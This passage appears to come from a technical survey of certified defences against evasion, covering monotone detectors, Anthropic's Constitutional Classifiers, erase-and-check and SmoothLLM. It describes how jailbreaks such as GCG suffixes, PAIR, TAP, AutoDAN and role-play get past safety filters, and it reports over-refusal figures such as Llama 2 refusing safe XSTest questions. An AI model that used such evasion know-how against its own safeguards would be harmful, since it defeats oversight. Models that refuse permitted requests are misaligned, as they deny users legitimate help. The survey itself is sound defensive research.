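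In their cryptojacking example, the verifier finds that a page with three web workers scores lower than one that is otherwise the same but has a single worker. The toy detector can have this fault too. Suppose its rules are:

- w ≥ 1 adds 1.0.
- h = 1 adds 1.5.
- w ≥ 2 adds a, which is −0.6 after the booster has run.
- w ≥ 2 and h = 1 together add b, which is 0.2.

The booster might have learned the negative weight because many harmless pages in the training data used several workers. A page with mining code scores 2.5 if it uses one worker and 2.1 if it uses three. The verifier returns this pair, and the fixer turns it into the constraint that the page with three workers must score at least as high as the page with one, so a + b ≥ 0.

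Training continues with projected gradient descent. After each ordinary step towards better accuracy, the method moves the weights to the nearest values that satisfy the constraints. Without the accuracy step, weights of a = −0.6 and b = 0.2 would move to a = −0.4 and b = 0.4, the nearest values that sum to zero.

The two pages now score the same, but the verifier runs again and finds another pair. Neither page in this pair contains mining code, so b has no effect, and the page with three workers still scores lower than the page with one. This pair adds a second constraint, a ≥ 0, and the nearest weights that satisfy both constraints are a = 0 and b = 0.4.

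| Page | Before repair | After first repair | After second repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining code, one worker | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Mining code, three workers | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| No mining code, one worker | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| No mining code, three workers | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

This time the solver finds no violation, so the detector is monotone in the number of workers. The repaired detector still makes a useful distinction, since additional workers raise the score only when the page contains mining code. The booster can now add more rules, and then the fixer starts again.

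Nobody knows in general whether such a loop will finish. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023) proves that it finishes for some problems simpler than neural network repair and shows that it can run forever in a more general setting. A loop that never ends uses up computing time, but it cannot produce a false guarantee, because it stops only when a proof succeeds. The paper also reports that repair is much faster when the verifier is combined with quick search programs, which can find counterexamples but cannot prove that none exist.

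### What the guarantees cost

Chen and colleagues compared their spam-account classifier with one trained by XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees. The XGBoost classifier satisfied none of the five properties. When their own classifier was verified to satisfy all five, its share of spam accounts caught was 5.4% lower and its false alarm rate was 0.1% higher. If both figures are percentage points, the verified classifier missed 540 more of every 10,000 spam accounts and flagged 10 more of every 10,000 legitimate ones.

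This is a smaller loss than Fleshman and colleagues found for their email filters with non-negative weights, or Incer and colleagues for their monotone trees, though the comparison is rough because the data and the attackers differ. The approach has a plausible advantage because Chen and colleagues can require monotonicity only where a feature has a clear direction and use looser limits elsewhere, so evidence of harmlessness can still count. The email filters couldn't count any word as evidence of harmlessness, because an attacker might have added it as padding.

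The size of the loss also depends on the constants. A very large c makes stability almost meaningless, and a δ close to 100% limits the high-confidence guarantee to a few extreme accounts. Saying that a classifier satisfies five properties is therefore incomplete without the values of c, δ and ε. Calzavara and colleagues used the same constants as Chen and colleagues, so their results are easier to compare.

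A developer whose classifier fails a check may also want to know how widespread the failures are. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) divides a tree ensemble's input space into regions and estimates how many contain inputs whose classification can be flipped by a small change to chosen features. The estimate has a proven error bound that holds with a stated probability. It could help a developer choose between two imperfect classifiers, but attackers can still evade a classifier with a low count if they can easily reach its few vulnerable regions.

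### Global properties for neural networks

Fu and colleagues apply a similar repair loop to ordinary ReLU networks that are already trained. The properties they target limit how much the output can change when the input changes in permitted ways. One application is individual fairness, under which two people who differ only in a sensitive attribute must get similar scores. Mathematically, this is stability, with the sensitive attribute in place of the feature a spammer can easily change.

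Verifying such a property normally requires a search over pairs of inputs, but Fu and colleagues search over single inputs. If the output changes by more than ε between two inputs that are at most D apart, its slope must exceed ε/D somewhere on the line between them. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions of constant slope, so a mixed-integer solver can look for regions steeper than ε/D. If there are none, the property holds, though finding one doesn't prove a violation.

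The method then makes the smallest change to the last layer's weights that satisfies the property in the regions found. Changing only these weights does not move the boundaries between regions. The repair may still cause violations in other regions, so the method repeats the search and repair.

Fu and colleagues prove that their method finds a repair whenever one exists. For a network that ends in a weighted sum, one always exists, because setting all the last layer's weights to zero makes the output constant. The proof therefore does not guarantee that the repaired network will be accurate, although in their tests the networks became much more robust and kept their performance. The properties they enforce limit both increases and decreases in the output, so they cannot express monotonicity.

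*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) avoids the search by building a limit on the network's Lipschitz constant into its design. The network has an extra class for inputs too close to a decision boundary to certify. A spam filter could flag everything in that class, though this would cause more false alarms. Like the small-neighbourhood property, the guarantee covers small changes to any feature. It does not cover a spammer who rewrites an entire profile, because that makes a large change to a few easily altered features.

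### Who decides what is cheap

The proofs of Chen and colleagues concern lists of feature values, and an expert has to choose those features and judge how attackers can change them. If the expert believes that followers are expensive and a new service starts selling them for almost nothing, the proofs remain correct, but the high-confidence guarantee no longer covers what spammers do. No verifier can detect this mistake, because the developer specifies which features are cheap as part of the property to be proved.

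Market prices can make the judgement less arbitrary. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (2022) bases the cost of changing a Twitter account's features on estimated darknet market prices for accounts with different characteristics. It also counts an account's followers as the attacker's gain, since an attack has to be worth its price. But the scenario is hypothetical, and the paper leaves out three features because the effect of account changes on them could not be calculated.

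Spam accounts suit these guarantees better than prompts do. The two Twitter datasets have 15 and 25 features, many with an obvious meaning, and some take time or money to change. Prompts have few such features, because an attacker can freely rewrite the whole prompt. If every feature is easy to change, the limit on how far the score can fall applies to every pair of inputs, so no two scores can differ by more than g⁻¹(δ). If the classifier passes even one input, then no input can reach the confidence δ, and the high-confidence guarantee covers no inputs.

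## How context changes whether a request is harmful

Monotonicity assumes that attackers can only add to a prompt, so unlike the high-confidence property, it can protect detections even when attackers can easily manipulate every feature. But a monotone classifier must flag any text that contains a flagged passage, even if the full text is harmless, as when a news report quotes a threat.

### Harmful text inside harmless text

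Suppose inserting words into a harmful text h can produce a harmless text b. A monotone classifier that flags h also flags b, which is a false alarm, and one that does not flag h misses a harmful text. A larger network or better training data cannot change this, because it follows from monotonicity alone.

| Harmful text | Harmless text that contains it | What the added words do |
|---|---|---|
| "Write a threatening letter to my landlord" | "Does this post break our forum's rules? 'Write a threatening letter to my landlord'" | Quote it for a moderation task |
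| "Help me read my sister's private messages" | "Do not help me read my sister's private messages, even if I ask" | Negate it |
| "Ways to trick pensioners out of their savings" | "Which ways to trick pensioners out of their savings should my grandmother watch out for?" | Turn it into a safety question |

Added words can also make a harmless text harmful, as when "threatening" is inserted into "Write a letter to my landlord". A monotone classifier can handle this because its score may rise as words are added. Monotonicity is a problem only when added words reduce the harm, as when a moderator quotes the request.

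Long inputs make the conflict worse, because the words of the harmful text need not be adjacent. A long novel probably contains the words "how", "do", "I", "steal", "a" and "car" in that order, many pages apart. A classifier that is monotone in the insertion order and flags "How do I steal a car" must then flag the novel too. Screening classifiers do receive long inputs. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the checks on two recent Claude models cover files, web search results and stored memories as well as the user's message, so text the user never typed can set off a flag.

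A narrower order would allow additions only before and after the original text, so the novel would be above the question only if it contained the question word for word. But the guarantee would no longer cover words inserted in the middle, and all three pairs in the table would still conflict because each longer text contains the shorter one intact. The same conflict arises for filters that delete parts of a prompt and check what remains.

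### The smallest possible number of errors

A harmful text and a harmless text that contains it form a conflicting pair. The minimum number of errors a monotone classifier can make on a test set equals the maximum number of conflicting pairs that can be chosen from that set without using any text twice.

The first half follows from the argument above. Each chosen pair forces at least one error, and these errors are all different because no two pairs share a text.

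For the second half, call the two texts in a chosen pair partners. Put a mark on every harmful text that has no partner, and then apply two rules until they add no more marks:

- If a harmful text has a mark, mark every harmless text that contains it.
- If a harmless text has a mark, mark its partner.

The classifier flags any text that is marked as harmful or contains a text marked as harmful. It is monotone because any text that contains a flagged text also contains the marked text that triggered the flag.

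Every marked harmless text has a partner. If one did not, the marks that led to it would form a chain from a harmful text without a partner to a harmless text without one. Pairing each harmful text in the chain with the next harmless text would produce one more pair than before, which contradicts the choice of m as the maximum.

It remains to count the errors. If the classifier flags a harmless text, that text contains a marked harmful text, so it has a mark and therefore a partner. The partner also has a mark, so the classifier flags it correctly. If the classifier misses a harmful text, that text has no mark, so it must have a partner. The partner has no mark either, so the classifier passes it correctly. Every error therefore belongs to a chosen pair, and no pair contains two errors, which leaves at most m. (This is a case of Kőnig's theorem, a standard result about pairings.)

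When conflicting pairs share a text, they force fewer errors than there are pairs. If three moderators quote the same threatening request, there are three conflicting pairs, but m is only 1, because missing the request avoids all three false alarms. The theorem counts misses and false alarms equally, but an operator who considers one miss worse than three false alarms would flag all four texts.

For a larger example, take 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts. Suppose that 150 of the harmful prompts each appear inside one harmless prompt, a different one each time, and that there are no other conflicts. The best monotone classifier makes 150 errors on the 2,000 prompts, so its accuracy cannot exceed 92.5%. The operator can choose how to divide the errors:

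| Harmful prompts flagged, out of the 150 in pairs | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15% | 0% |
| 100 | 5% | 10% |
| 150 | 0% | 15% |

The two rates add up to at least 15% however the operator trains the classifier. Ordinary traffic may contain far fewer conflicts than a test set of difficult prompts, but operators can tolerate very few false alarms. If one harmless prompt in 1,000 contained a text that a monotone classifier flagged, these false alarms alone would affect 0.1% of harmless prompts, twice the share of traffic that Cunningham and colleagues' final system refuses.

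### Prompts that look alike

In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) tested how well language models distinguish harmless requests from harmful ones with similar wording. They wrote 250 safe questions, 25 for each of ten ways a safe question can resemble an unsafe one, and then changed a few words to make 200 unsafe questions. For example, a question about killing a Python process becomes one about killing a person. They read every answer themselves instead of relying on an automatic check for refusals.

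Meta's Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe questions. It did worst on the 25 questions that are safe only because of a stated context, such as a video game, and fully refused 24 of them. In most cases its answer acknowledged the game but refused anyway. OpenAI's GPT-4 fully refused 6.4% of the safe questions and none of those with a stated context. It also refused all but one of the unsafe questions. These models are long out of date, but the results show that a system that takes context into account can sort most such prompts correctly.

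Most of these contrasts replace a word, so neither question contains the other and a monotone classifier could get both right. Other safe questions contain a suspicious one. For example, "How can I build a weapon in Minecraft?" contains "How can I build a weapon?", so a classifier that is monotone in the insertion order cannot flag the shorter question and pass the longer one. Röttger and colleagues did not count such cases, so their results do not give a value for m.

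A harder test rewrites both harmful and harmless requests in the style of jailbreaks. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) did this with 300 requests of each kind. One detector it tested, Latent Guard, compares a language model's internal state at the end of the user's message with the average states for harmful and harmless prompts. It flags the message if the state is closer to the harmful average.

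One measure of a detector's error is the share of harmful prompts it passes plus the share of harmless prompts it flags. A coin flip gives a sum of 1. The detector Latent Guard had a sum between 0.78 and 0.96 on each of 15 language models, so it was close to guessing. Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier, reached 0.50, which is better but still poor. Moving Latent Guard's threshold would not have helped much, because its scores for harmful and harmless prompts overlapped.

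If every harmful prompt in a balanced test set appeared inside a different harmless prompt, a monotone classifier could also achieve a sum of at most 1. The wrapped prompts were not nested in this way, so the theorem does not explain Latent Guard's failure. The experiment shows that a detector without a monotone constraint can also fail when the surrounding text gives no clue.

A detector that works well in one context may not work well in another. Mishra and colleagues trained a simple detector on 4,000 prompts and set its threshold using harmless requests that contained one or two alarming words. It caught more harmful prompts than the language models' own refusals did. But at the same threshold, it flagged 59% of the harmless requests wrapped in jailbreak-style text, while the models refused 4% of them.

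Ordinary guardrail classifiers are not monotone, so added text can make them miss harm they would otherwise detect. In *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025), appending the same text to harmful responses raised the miss rate of one classifier, Granite Guardian-3.1-2B, from 3% to 34%. These classifiers can use context to recognize that a text is harmless, but an attacker can exploit the same ability.

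### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic trains its classifiers on examples that a language model writes from a constitution, a list of rules in ordinary language that describes forbidden and permitted content. For chemical weapons, forbidden content includes how to purify restricted chemicals, and permitted content includes explanations of the properties of household chemicals. *Constitutional Classifiers* explains that describing permitted content is essential for avoiding needless refusals. These descriptions are used to generate examples of harmless requests about sensitive subjects. A monotone classifier might be unable to let such requests through.

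The 2025 system used one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's reply. The reply classifier gives a new score after every token (a word or part of a word) and stops the reply when the score exceeds the threshold. The system cannot take back that decision, so the decision depends on the highest score so far:

max(s₁, s₂, …, s_T),

where s_t is the score after t tokens. This maximum cannot fall as the reply gets longer, just as new lines in a malware log could not lower the monotone detector's score. A harmless ending therefore cannot undo a detection. If Granite Guardian had worked this way, it would have kept a miss rate of at most 3% in the experiment above, because the original responses were the beginnings of the longer ones.

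The protection covers only text added at the end. Each score depends on everything that came before it, so a different beginning can lower all the later scores. The protection also has the usual drawback that clarifying context can come too late. If a reply quotes a threat and then explains why the threat is illegal, the classifier may stop the reply before the explanation appears.

A reply can be impossible to judge without the question. "Mix the two and leave the jar closed overnight" is harmless advice about oats but could be dangerous advice about chemicals. Red-teamers had found attacks that worked because neither of the older system's two classifiers received both sides of the conversation. So Cunningham and colleagues replaced them with an exchange classifier, which first checks the prompt and then checks the reply in the context of the prompt while the model is writing it.

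Participants found 13 serious attacks on the older system in 695,000 queries, and 2 on the exchange classifier in 226,000. Serious attacks drew detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. The exchange classifier's rate was about half the older system's, but there were few serious attacks on either. If the two systems were equally robust and the attacks independent, a difference at least this large in favour of the exchange classifier would occur about a quarter of the time. Participants also reported spending longer on universal jailbreaks, which worked on all eight questions, with an average of 27 hours for each of four on the older system and 100 hours for the only one on the exchange classifier.

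Reading both sides of the conversation with a large classifier took 50% more computation than the older system, so the later versions screen in two stages. In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of numbers the language model has already produced while writing its reply. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, a separate classifier based on a small Claude model.

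| System | Computation, older system = 100 | Serious attacks found per million queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, small classifier first | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, linear probe first | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system uses about 1% as much compute as the language model, compared with 23.7% for the system published in 2025. It also reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. That comparison probably overstates the improvement, because the older figure was an increase in refusals and was not statistically significant. When Cunningham and colleagues compare their own versions in a table, refusals fall by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%.

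The 2025 system shows why success in red-teaming is not a proof. Participants spent more than 3,000 hours on a prototype without finding a universal jailbreak, although that prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. Anthropic then opened an improved version to the public for a week. It withstood the first five days, but by the end of the week one of the 339 participants had found a universal jailbreak. The final system of 2026 has no proof either, and red-teamers found one serious attack on it in 198,000 attempts. A monotone classifier could provide a guarantee against padding, which testing cannot provide, but it would lose much of the ability to use context that these systems rely on.

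### Letting context features lower the score

One way to ease the conflict between monotonicity and context is to make the score monotone in only some features. Let a be the features that measure harmful content and c the features that describe the context. The score f(a, c) must never fall when a rises if c stays fixed, but changing c can move it either way. A moderation question that quotes a request has a different c from the request itself, so the classifier can flag the request and pass the question. Similarly, context can lower the score in a language model whose attention layers are unconstrained.

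The guarantee then covers only additions that leave c unchanged. If the attacker can write any context, a detection is certain to survive only if the score stays above the threshold in the most innocent context available:

min f(a, c) ≥ τ, taken over all contexts c.

The minimum of f over all contexts depends only on a, and is monotone in a because raising a cannot lower f in any context. Like the easily changed features of a spam account, context can therefore improve results on ordinary traffic but cannot increase the number of guaranteed detections.

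The method works better when the context comes from outside the text. Suppose the toy filter, which flags prompts at a score of 3, subtracts 2 if the request comes from a verified laboratory account. A prompt that names a toxin and asks for instructions scores 3.5 from an ordinary account and 1.5 from a verified one. Adding text to a prompt cannot change the account's status, so the guarantee against padding holds for both kinds of user. To get the lower score, an attacker would have to take over a verified account or obtain one by fraud, much as malware authors obtained signing certificates.

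Account status can also lower the minimum number of errors. If 90 of the 150 harmless prompts in the earlier example came from verified accounts and all the harmful ones came from ordinary accounts, those 90 pairs would no longer conflict, and the minimum would fall from 150 to 60. Anthropic already uses account trust signals and has a verification programme for life-science organisations. However, account status doesn't help the moderator with an ordinary account who pastes in a threat.

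### An order on meaning

The conflict arises because the insertion order treats a quoted request as if it were still a request. A better order might place x′ above x if a full answer to x′ would give the user at least as much harmful help as a full answer to x. In this order, a request for a threatening letter is not below a question about whether that request breaks the rules, because answering the question does not produce the letter. If a text's harm means the amount of harmful help that a full answer would provide, harm is monotone in this order by definition, so no harmful text is below a harmless one.

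This order would also cover rewording, which the insertion order does not. Two wordings of the same request would each rank at least as high as the other, so a monotone classifier would have to give them the same score.

A classifier receives words, so a feature map must first turn them into a description of what the user wants, which is difficult. The proof covers only the step from that description to the score. If an attacker adds text that makes the feature map leave out part of the request, the description moves lower in the order, and the score can fall with it. The guarantee therefore requires a feature map that attackers cannot mislead in this way, and building one is most of the original problem. Gimenez and colleagues' result that suitable features always exist does not help in finding such a map.

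Existing features of this kind do not look reliable enough. Latent Guard reads a part of the language model's internal state that earlier research had identified with harmfulness. In Mishra and colleagues' tests, it ranked harmful prompts less accurately when they included a persuasive justification, and training on 20 times as much data did not fix this.

A classifier that sees only the text of a request would make some errors even if it understood the text perfectly. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) points out that producing a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. A vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack might send the same question word for word, and the classifier would have to treat them alike.

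### A monotone first stage

A third option is to use the monotone classifier only for the first stage and let a second stage, which reads the context, decide what to do with flagged inputs. The first stage would escalate both the threatening request and the moderation question that quotes it. The second would block the request and clear the question.

Let f₁ be the monotone score and τ₁ its threshold. The system blocks x if

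f₁(x) ≥ τ₁ and the second stage also decides to block x.

Suppose an attacker adds text to a blocked input x to make x′. Monotonicity gives f₁(x′) ≥ f₁(x) ≥ τ₁, so the first stage must escalate x′. The second stage can still clear it, so monotonicity doesn't guarantee that x′ is blocked.

A more capable second stage would not restore the guarantee. If the system blocks the request but passes the question that contains it, adding words changes its final decision from "block" to "pass", which violates monotonicity however many stages the system has. If the second stage were also monotone, the guarantee would hold, but the system could not pass the question without also passing the request. The minimum-error result applies to any system's final decision, so a system that makes fewer than 150 errors in the earlier example cannot be monotone.

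Anthropic's final system shows how a second stage can reverse the first. It combines the two scores as

0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

Suppose the probe were monotone and the threshold were 0. If added text raised the probe score from 2 to 2.5 but lowered the classifier score from 1 to −4, the combined score would fall from 1.55 to −0.425, and the exchange would pass. In practice, the system escalates 5.5% of traffic to the second stage and refuses only 0.05%, so more than 99% of escalated exchanges pass.

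A guarantee of escalation still has some value. In an ordinary two-stage system, an attacker's request that gets past the first stage, which uses little computation, never reaches the better classifier in the second. If the first stage were monotone, padding a request that it already escalates would not stop the escalation. A monotone first stage would also escalate many harmless texts, but Cunningham and colleagues report that the second stage accounts for nearly all of such a system's computation. Escalating ten times as much traffic would therefore raise the computation from 3.5 to roughly 35 on the scale in the table, about a third of what the older system uses.

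A designer could also limit how much the second stage can lower the score. Let the system block x if f₁(x) − d(x) ≥ τ, where d(x) is the second stage's reduction and always lies between 0 and c. If f₁(x) ≥ τ + c, then for every x′ above x,

f₁(x′) − d(x′) ≥ f₁(x) − c ≥ τ.

No addition to a prompt can then reverse the strongest detections, as in Chen and colleagues' high-confidence property. If the harmful prompts in 40 of the 150 pairs scored that high, the system would unavoidably raise 40 false alarms. The second stage could clear the harmless prompts in the other 110 pairs and still block the harmful ones, but without a guarantee that an attacker could not fool it on those pairs.

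If false alarms are less disruptive, they don't need to be cleared. When Anthropic's classifiers flag a biology request to Claude Fable 5, one of its most capable models, a weaker Claude model answers instead. At launch, Anthropic blocked almost all biology requests to Fable 5 in this way, and Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* found that even "What is protein?" triggered the switch. In August 2026, Anthropic retrained the classifier and reported about 85% fewer switches in its tests, though it still deliberately blocks some requests that are very likely harmless.

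These classifiers are not monotone, but a monotone one could also send flagged requests to a weaker model and keep its guarantee, because no later stage would send them back to the stronger model. The moderator who quotes a threat would get a somewhat worse answer instead of a refusal. The guarantee would cover only access to the stronger model, so its value would depend on how much harmful help the weaker model can give.

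## Prompt filters that delete text and check what remains

A developer can get a guarantee against padding without training a monotone network. If an attacker disguises a harmful request by adding text, deleting that text restores the request, and an ordinary filter may then detect it. Since the added words can't be identified in advance, the procedure tries many deletions and runs the filter on what remains each time. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) calls this procedure erase-and-check and proves that it catches every disguise up to a chosen length.

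### Erase-and-check

Let h be the base filter, with h(P) = 1 if it flags prompt P and h(P) = 0 if it passes P. Erase-and-check runs h on the whole prompt and on every remainder that it can make by deleting up to d tokens in an allowed way. It flags the prompt if h flags any of these texts. The allowed deletions depend on where the attacker may add text:

- If the attacker adds a suffix, the procedure deletes the last token, then the last two, and so on up to the last d.
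- If the attacker inserts one unbroken block anywhere, it deletes every block of up to d tokens.
- If the attacker scatters single tokens through the prompt, it deletes every set of up to d tokens.

Suppose h flags "Help me read my sister's private messages" but passes the same request when three nonsense words follow it. With d = 3, the procedure also checks the prompt with the last word deleted, then the last two, then the last three. Deleting the last three leaves the original request, which h flags, so the procedure flags the prompt.

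The same proof works in general. Suppose h flags P, and the attacker turns P into P′ by adding at most d tokens of the kind covered. One of the sets that the procedure deletes is exactly the added tokens, which leaves P. Since h flags P, the procedure flags P′. The proof doesn't depend on how h works or which tokens the attacker chose.

If the base filter h is a language model that may give different answers to the same text, the procedure flags the attacked prompt P′ with at least the probability that h flags the original prompt P. Averaged over a set of harmful prompts, the procedure's detection rate under attack is therefore at least as high as the base filter's rate without an attack. A developer can measure this certified detection rate on ordinary harmful prompts, without running any attacks.

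Like a monotone classifier's guarantee, the certificate protects flags but not passes, and it does not cover harmful prompts that the base filter misses.

### The maximum over all deletions

Removing the limit on deletions turns any filter into a monotone one. Let f(P) be an ordinary filter's harm score, and define

f\*(P) = max f(Q), taken over every text Q that deleting words from P can produce, including P itself.

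If P′ is above P in the insertion order, deletions from P′ can produce every text that deletions from P can. As with max-pooling in the malware detectors, the larger collection cannot have a lower maximum, so f\*(P′) ≥ f\*(P) for any original filter.

Among filters that are monotone in the insertion order and keep all of f's detections, f\* gives the fewest false alarms. Suppose g is monotone and never scores a text lower than f does. For every Q inside P, g(P) ≥ g(Q) ≥ f(Q), so g(P) is at least the maximum of these f(Q), which is f\*(P). At any threshold, g therefore flags everything that f\* flags, including its false alarms.

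That minimum can still be high. Every monotone filter must make errors when harmless texts contain harmful ones, and f\* also inherits any mistakes that f makes on fragments.

Erase-and-check is a version of this construction that deletes at most d tokens. With d = 0 it is the base filter, and when d reaches the length of the prompt and deletions can be scattered, it gives the same decisions as f\*. For values of d in between, it is not monotone. With d = 20, a request that the base filter flags directly stays flagged after any 20 added tokens, but adding a 21st may get it past the filter. If the procedure has to delete 15 tokens before the base filter flags a request, the guarantee covers only 5 more added tokens.

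The bound also reduces false alarms, and so does restricting where deletions can occur. Given the safety question "Explain why you should never mix bleach and ammonia", a procedure that deletes blocks anywhere will check the version without "never", and a filter might well flag that version. If the procedure deletes only suffixes, every version that names both chemicals still contains "never".

With suffix deletion, the order of a prompt can affect whether it is flagged. If a moderator writes "Does this post break our forum's rules?" and then quotes a threat, every remainder that contains the threat also contains the question. If the moderator quotes the threat first and then asks the question, the procedure deletes the question, checks the threat alone, and flags the whole prompt if the base filter recognises the threat.

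### The number of checks

The number of remainders depends heavily on where the attacker can add text. For a received prompt of n = 50 tokens and a limit of d = 20, the counts, including the undeleted prompt, are:

| Covered additions | Formula | Texts to check |
|---|---|---|
| Suffix | d + 1 | 21 |
| One block anywhere | 1 + n + (n − 1) + … + (n − d + 1) | 811 |
| Scattered tokens | C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d) | about 114 trillion |
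| Any additions of any length | 2ⁿ | about 1,100 trillion |

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j tokens out of n. Some deletions produce the same text, so the true numbers can be slightly lower. A filter that checked a million texts a second would need more than three years for the scattered case. If the attacker inserts b separate blocks, the count grows roughly as (nd)ᵇ.

More checks also raise the chance of a false alarm. If a filter wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless texts and its errors were independent, 21 checks would produce a false alarm on about 2% of harmless prompts, and 811 checks on about 56%. The increase is usually smaller in practice because the remainders of a prompt resemble each other, which makes the filter's errors on them correlated. To reduce false alarms, a developer can train the base filter to recognise fragments of harmless prompts as harmless.

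### The 2023 experiments

Kumar and colleagues tried two base filters. One was Llama 2, which they asked whether each text was harmful. The other was DistilBERT, a small language model they trained as a classifier on harmful prompts, harmless prompts and fragments of harmless prompts.

Llama 2 detected 92% of 520 harmful prompts from AdvBench, a collection of openly harmful instructions. By the theorem, erase-and-check with this filter detects at least 92% of them after any covered attack. With suffix deletion and d = 20, the procedure passed 97% of 520 harmless prompts that ChatGPT wrote. Accuracy on harmless prompts fell faster as d increased when the procedure deleted blocks from anywhere in the prompt, and Kumar and colleagues stopped at d = 12 because of errors and running time.

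DistilBERT detected all 120 harmful test prompts, and with suffix deletion it passed about 98% of 120 harmless ones. It was also up to 20 times faster. Its results for the other kinds of deletion show how cost grows with the number of checks:

| Deletions | Maximum deleted | Harmless prompts passed | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| One block anywhere | 10 tokens | 98.3% | 0.28 |
| One block anywhere | 30 tokens | 98.3% | 0.30 |
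| Scattered tokens | 2 tokens | 100% | 0.32 |
| Scattered tokens | 4 tokens | 100% | 4.59 |
| Scattered tokens | 6 tokens | 99.2% | 28.11 |

A 28-second wait is impractical for a chatbot, and even then the filter protects against only six scattered tokens. The perfect detection rate is also uncertain. With no misses in 120 prompts, the true miss rate could still be about 2.5%, and DistilBERT had trained on other prompts from the same collection.

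Kumar and colleagues attacked DistilBERT with GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), an algorithm that uses a model's gradients to find a suffix, usually gibberish, that changes its output. Twelve added tokens reduced the detection rate of DistilBERT alone from 100% to zero. Erase-and-check is guaranteed to detect all of the same prompts as long as the suffix has at most d tokens.

The paper also reports tests of faster versions that have no guarantee. One checked a random 30% of the suffix deletions and still caught more than 90% of prompts with 20-token GCG suffixes, in less than 0.03 seconds each. This random sample included the deletion that removes exactly those 20 tokens only about 30% of the time. Most detections must therefore have come from remainders that still contained part of the suffix, so deleting only some of it was often enough to break the attack. Another version repeatedly deleted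 whichever token raised the harm score most, and caught 94% after nine rounds. These versions work because GCG suffixes tend to fail when partly deleted, and an attacker might find suffixes that don't.

### Attacks that rewrite the request

Newer attacks often rewrite a request or place it in a story instead of adding a short string to it. In *SoK: Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI*, Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested erase-and-check on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B against nine attacks. GCG, which adds a short string, never succeeded. PAIR and TAP, which use another language model to revise the prompt repeatedly, succeeded 28% and 44% of the time, respectively. AutoDAN, which combines and rewords earlier prompts to produce fluent new ones, succeeded 46% of the time.

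The defence also raised the share of harmless test prompts that the system refused from 8.0% to 46.8%. Kumar and colleagues measured a false alarm rate of only 3%, although their filters and prompts were different. A developer cannot assume that a low false alarm rate on one set of harmless prompts will carry over to another.

Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, investigated why such attacks work. They collected 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources and ran them on six openly available models. The prompts, which nobody had adapted to the defences, used fluent language and techniques such as role-play, invented personas and hypothetical scenarios. Some spread a harmful goal over several messages.

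Erase-and-check missed about 32% of these role-play attacks, and letting it erase more, up to half of the prompt, made no difference. The harmful goal in a role-play request is part of the story, so deleting the end only shortens the story and never leaves a plain request that the base filter recognises.

These failures do not contradict the theorem. If the attacker rewords the request, P is no longer inside P′, and if a story adds 300 tokens to the request, a limit of 20 is too low. In either case the guarantee no longer applies, and detection depends on whether the base filter flags one of the texts it checks. Erase-and-check still catches at least as many attacks as the base filter alone, because it flags everything that filter flags.

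### SmoothLLM

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) uses the fragility of GCG suffixes more directly. It makes N copies of a prompt and randomly changes a percentage q of the characters in each one. A language model answers every copy, and a judge program labels each answer harmful or harmless, so SmoothLLM screens the model's answers and not just the prompt. The system then returns an answer from the majority side, or a harmless one if there is a tie.

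Without SmoothLLM, GCG succeeded 98% of the time against Vicuna, an open model, and 51% of the time against Llama 2. SmoothLLM reduced both rates to below 1% when it used more than six copies of the prompt and replaced characters at random. The random changes also damaged ordinary prompts. On PIQA, a test of common sense about everyday objects, changing 5% of the characters reduced Llama 2's accuracy from 76.7% to 70.3%.

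The certificate assumes that the suffix is k-unstable, meaning that the attack fails if at least k of the suffix's characters change and succeeds otherwise. Suppose the prompt has m characters, s of them in the suffix, and the defence picks M characters to replace. The chance that at least k of these are in the suffix is

α = Σ C(s, i) · C(m − s, M − i) / C(m, M), summed over i from k to the smaller of M and s.

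(This leaves out the small chance that a random replacement is the same as the original character. Robey and colleagues print C(M, i) instead of C(s, i), but their version would give probabilities that add up to less than 1.)

Each copy is then harmless with probability α, independently of the others. The defence succeeds if at least half the copies are harmless, which has probability

Σ C(N, t) · αᵗ · (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed over t from N/2 (rounded up) to N.

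Unlike a certificate that a classifier's decision won't change, this one concerns safety, at least as the judge program defines it. But the proof that voting works relies on a strong assumption, that random changes break the attack, which has to be confirmed by experiment. An attacker can send a prompt that still works after a few letters are changed, as most requests in plain English do.

Robey and colleagues tried an adapted version of GCG, which did no better than the original. SmoothLLM also roughly halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4, which is useful but far from a guarantee. In one of Pratap and colleagues' case studies on fluent jailbreaks, random character changes raised the attacks' success rate.

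### A probabilistic certificate for SmoothLLM

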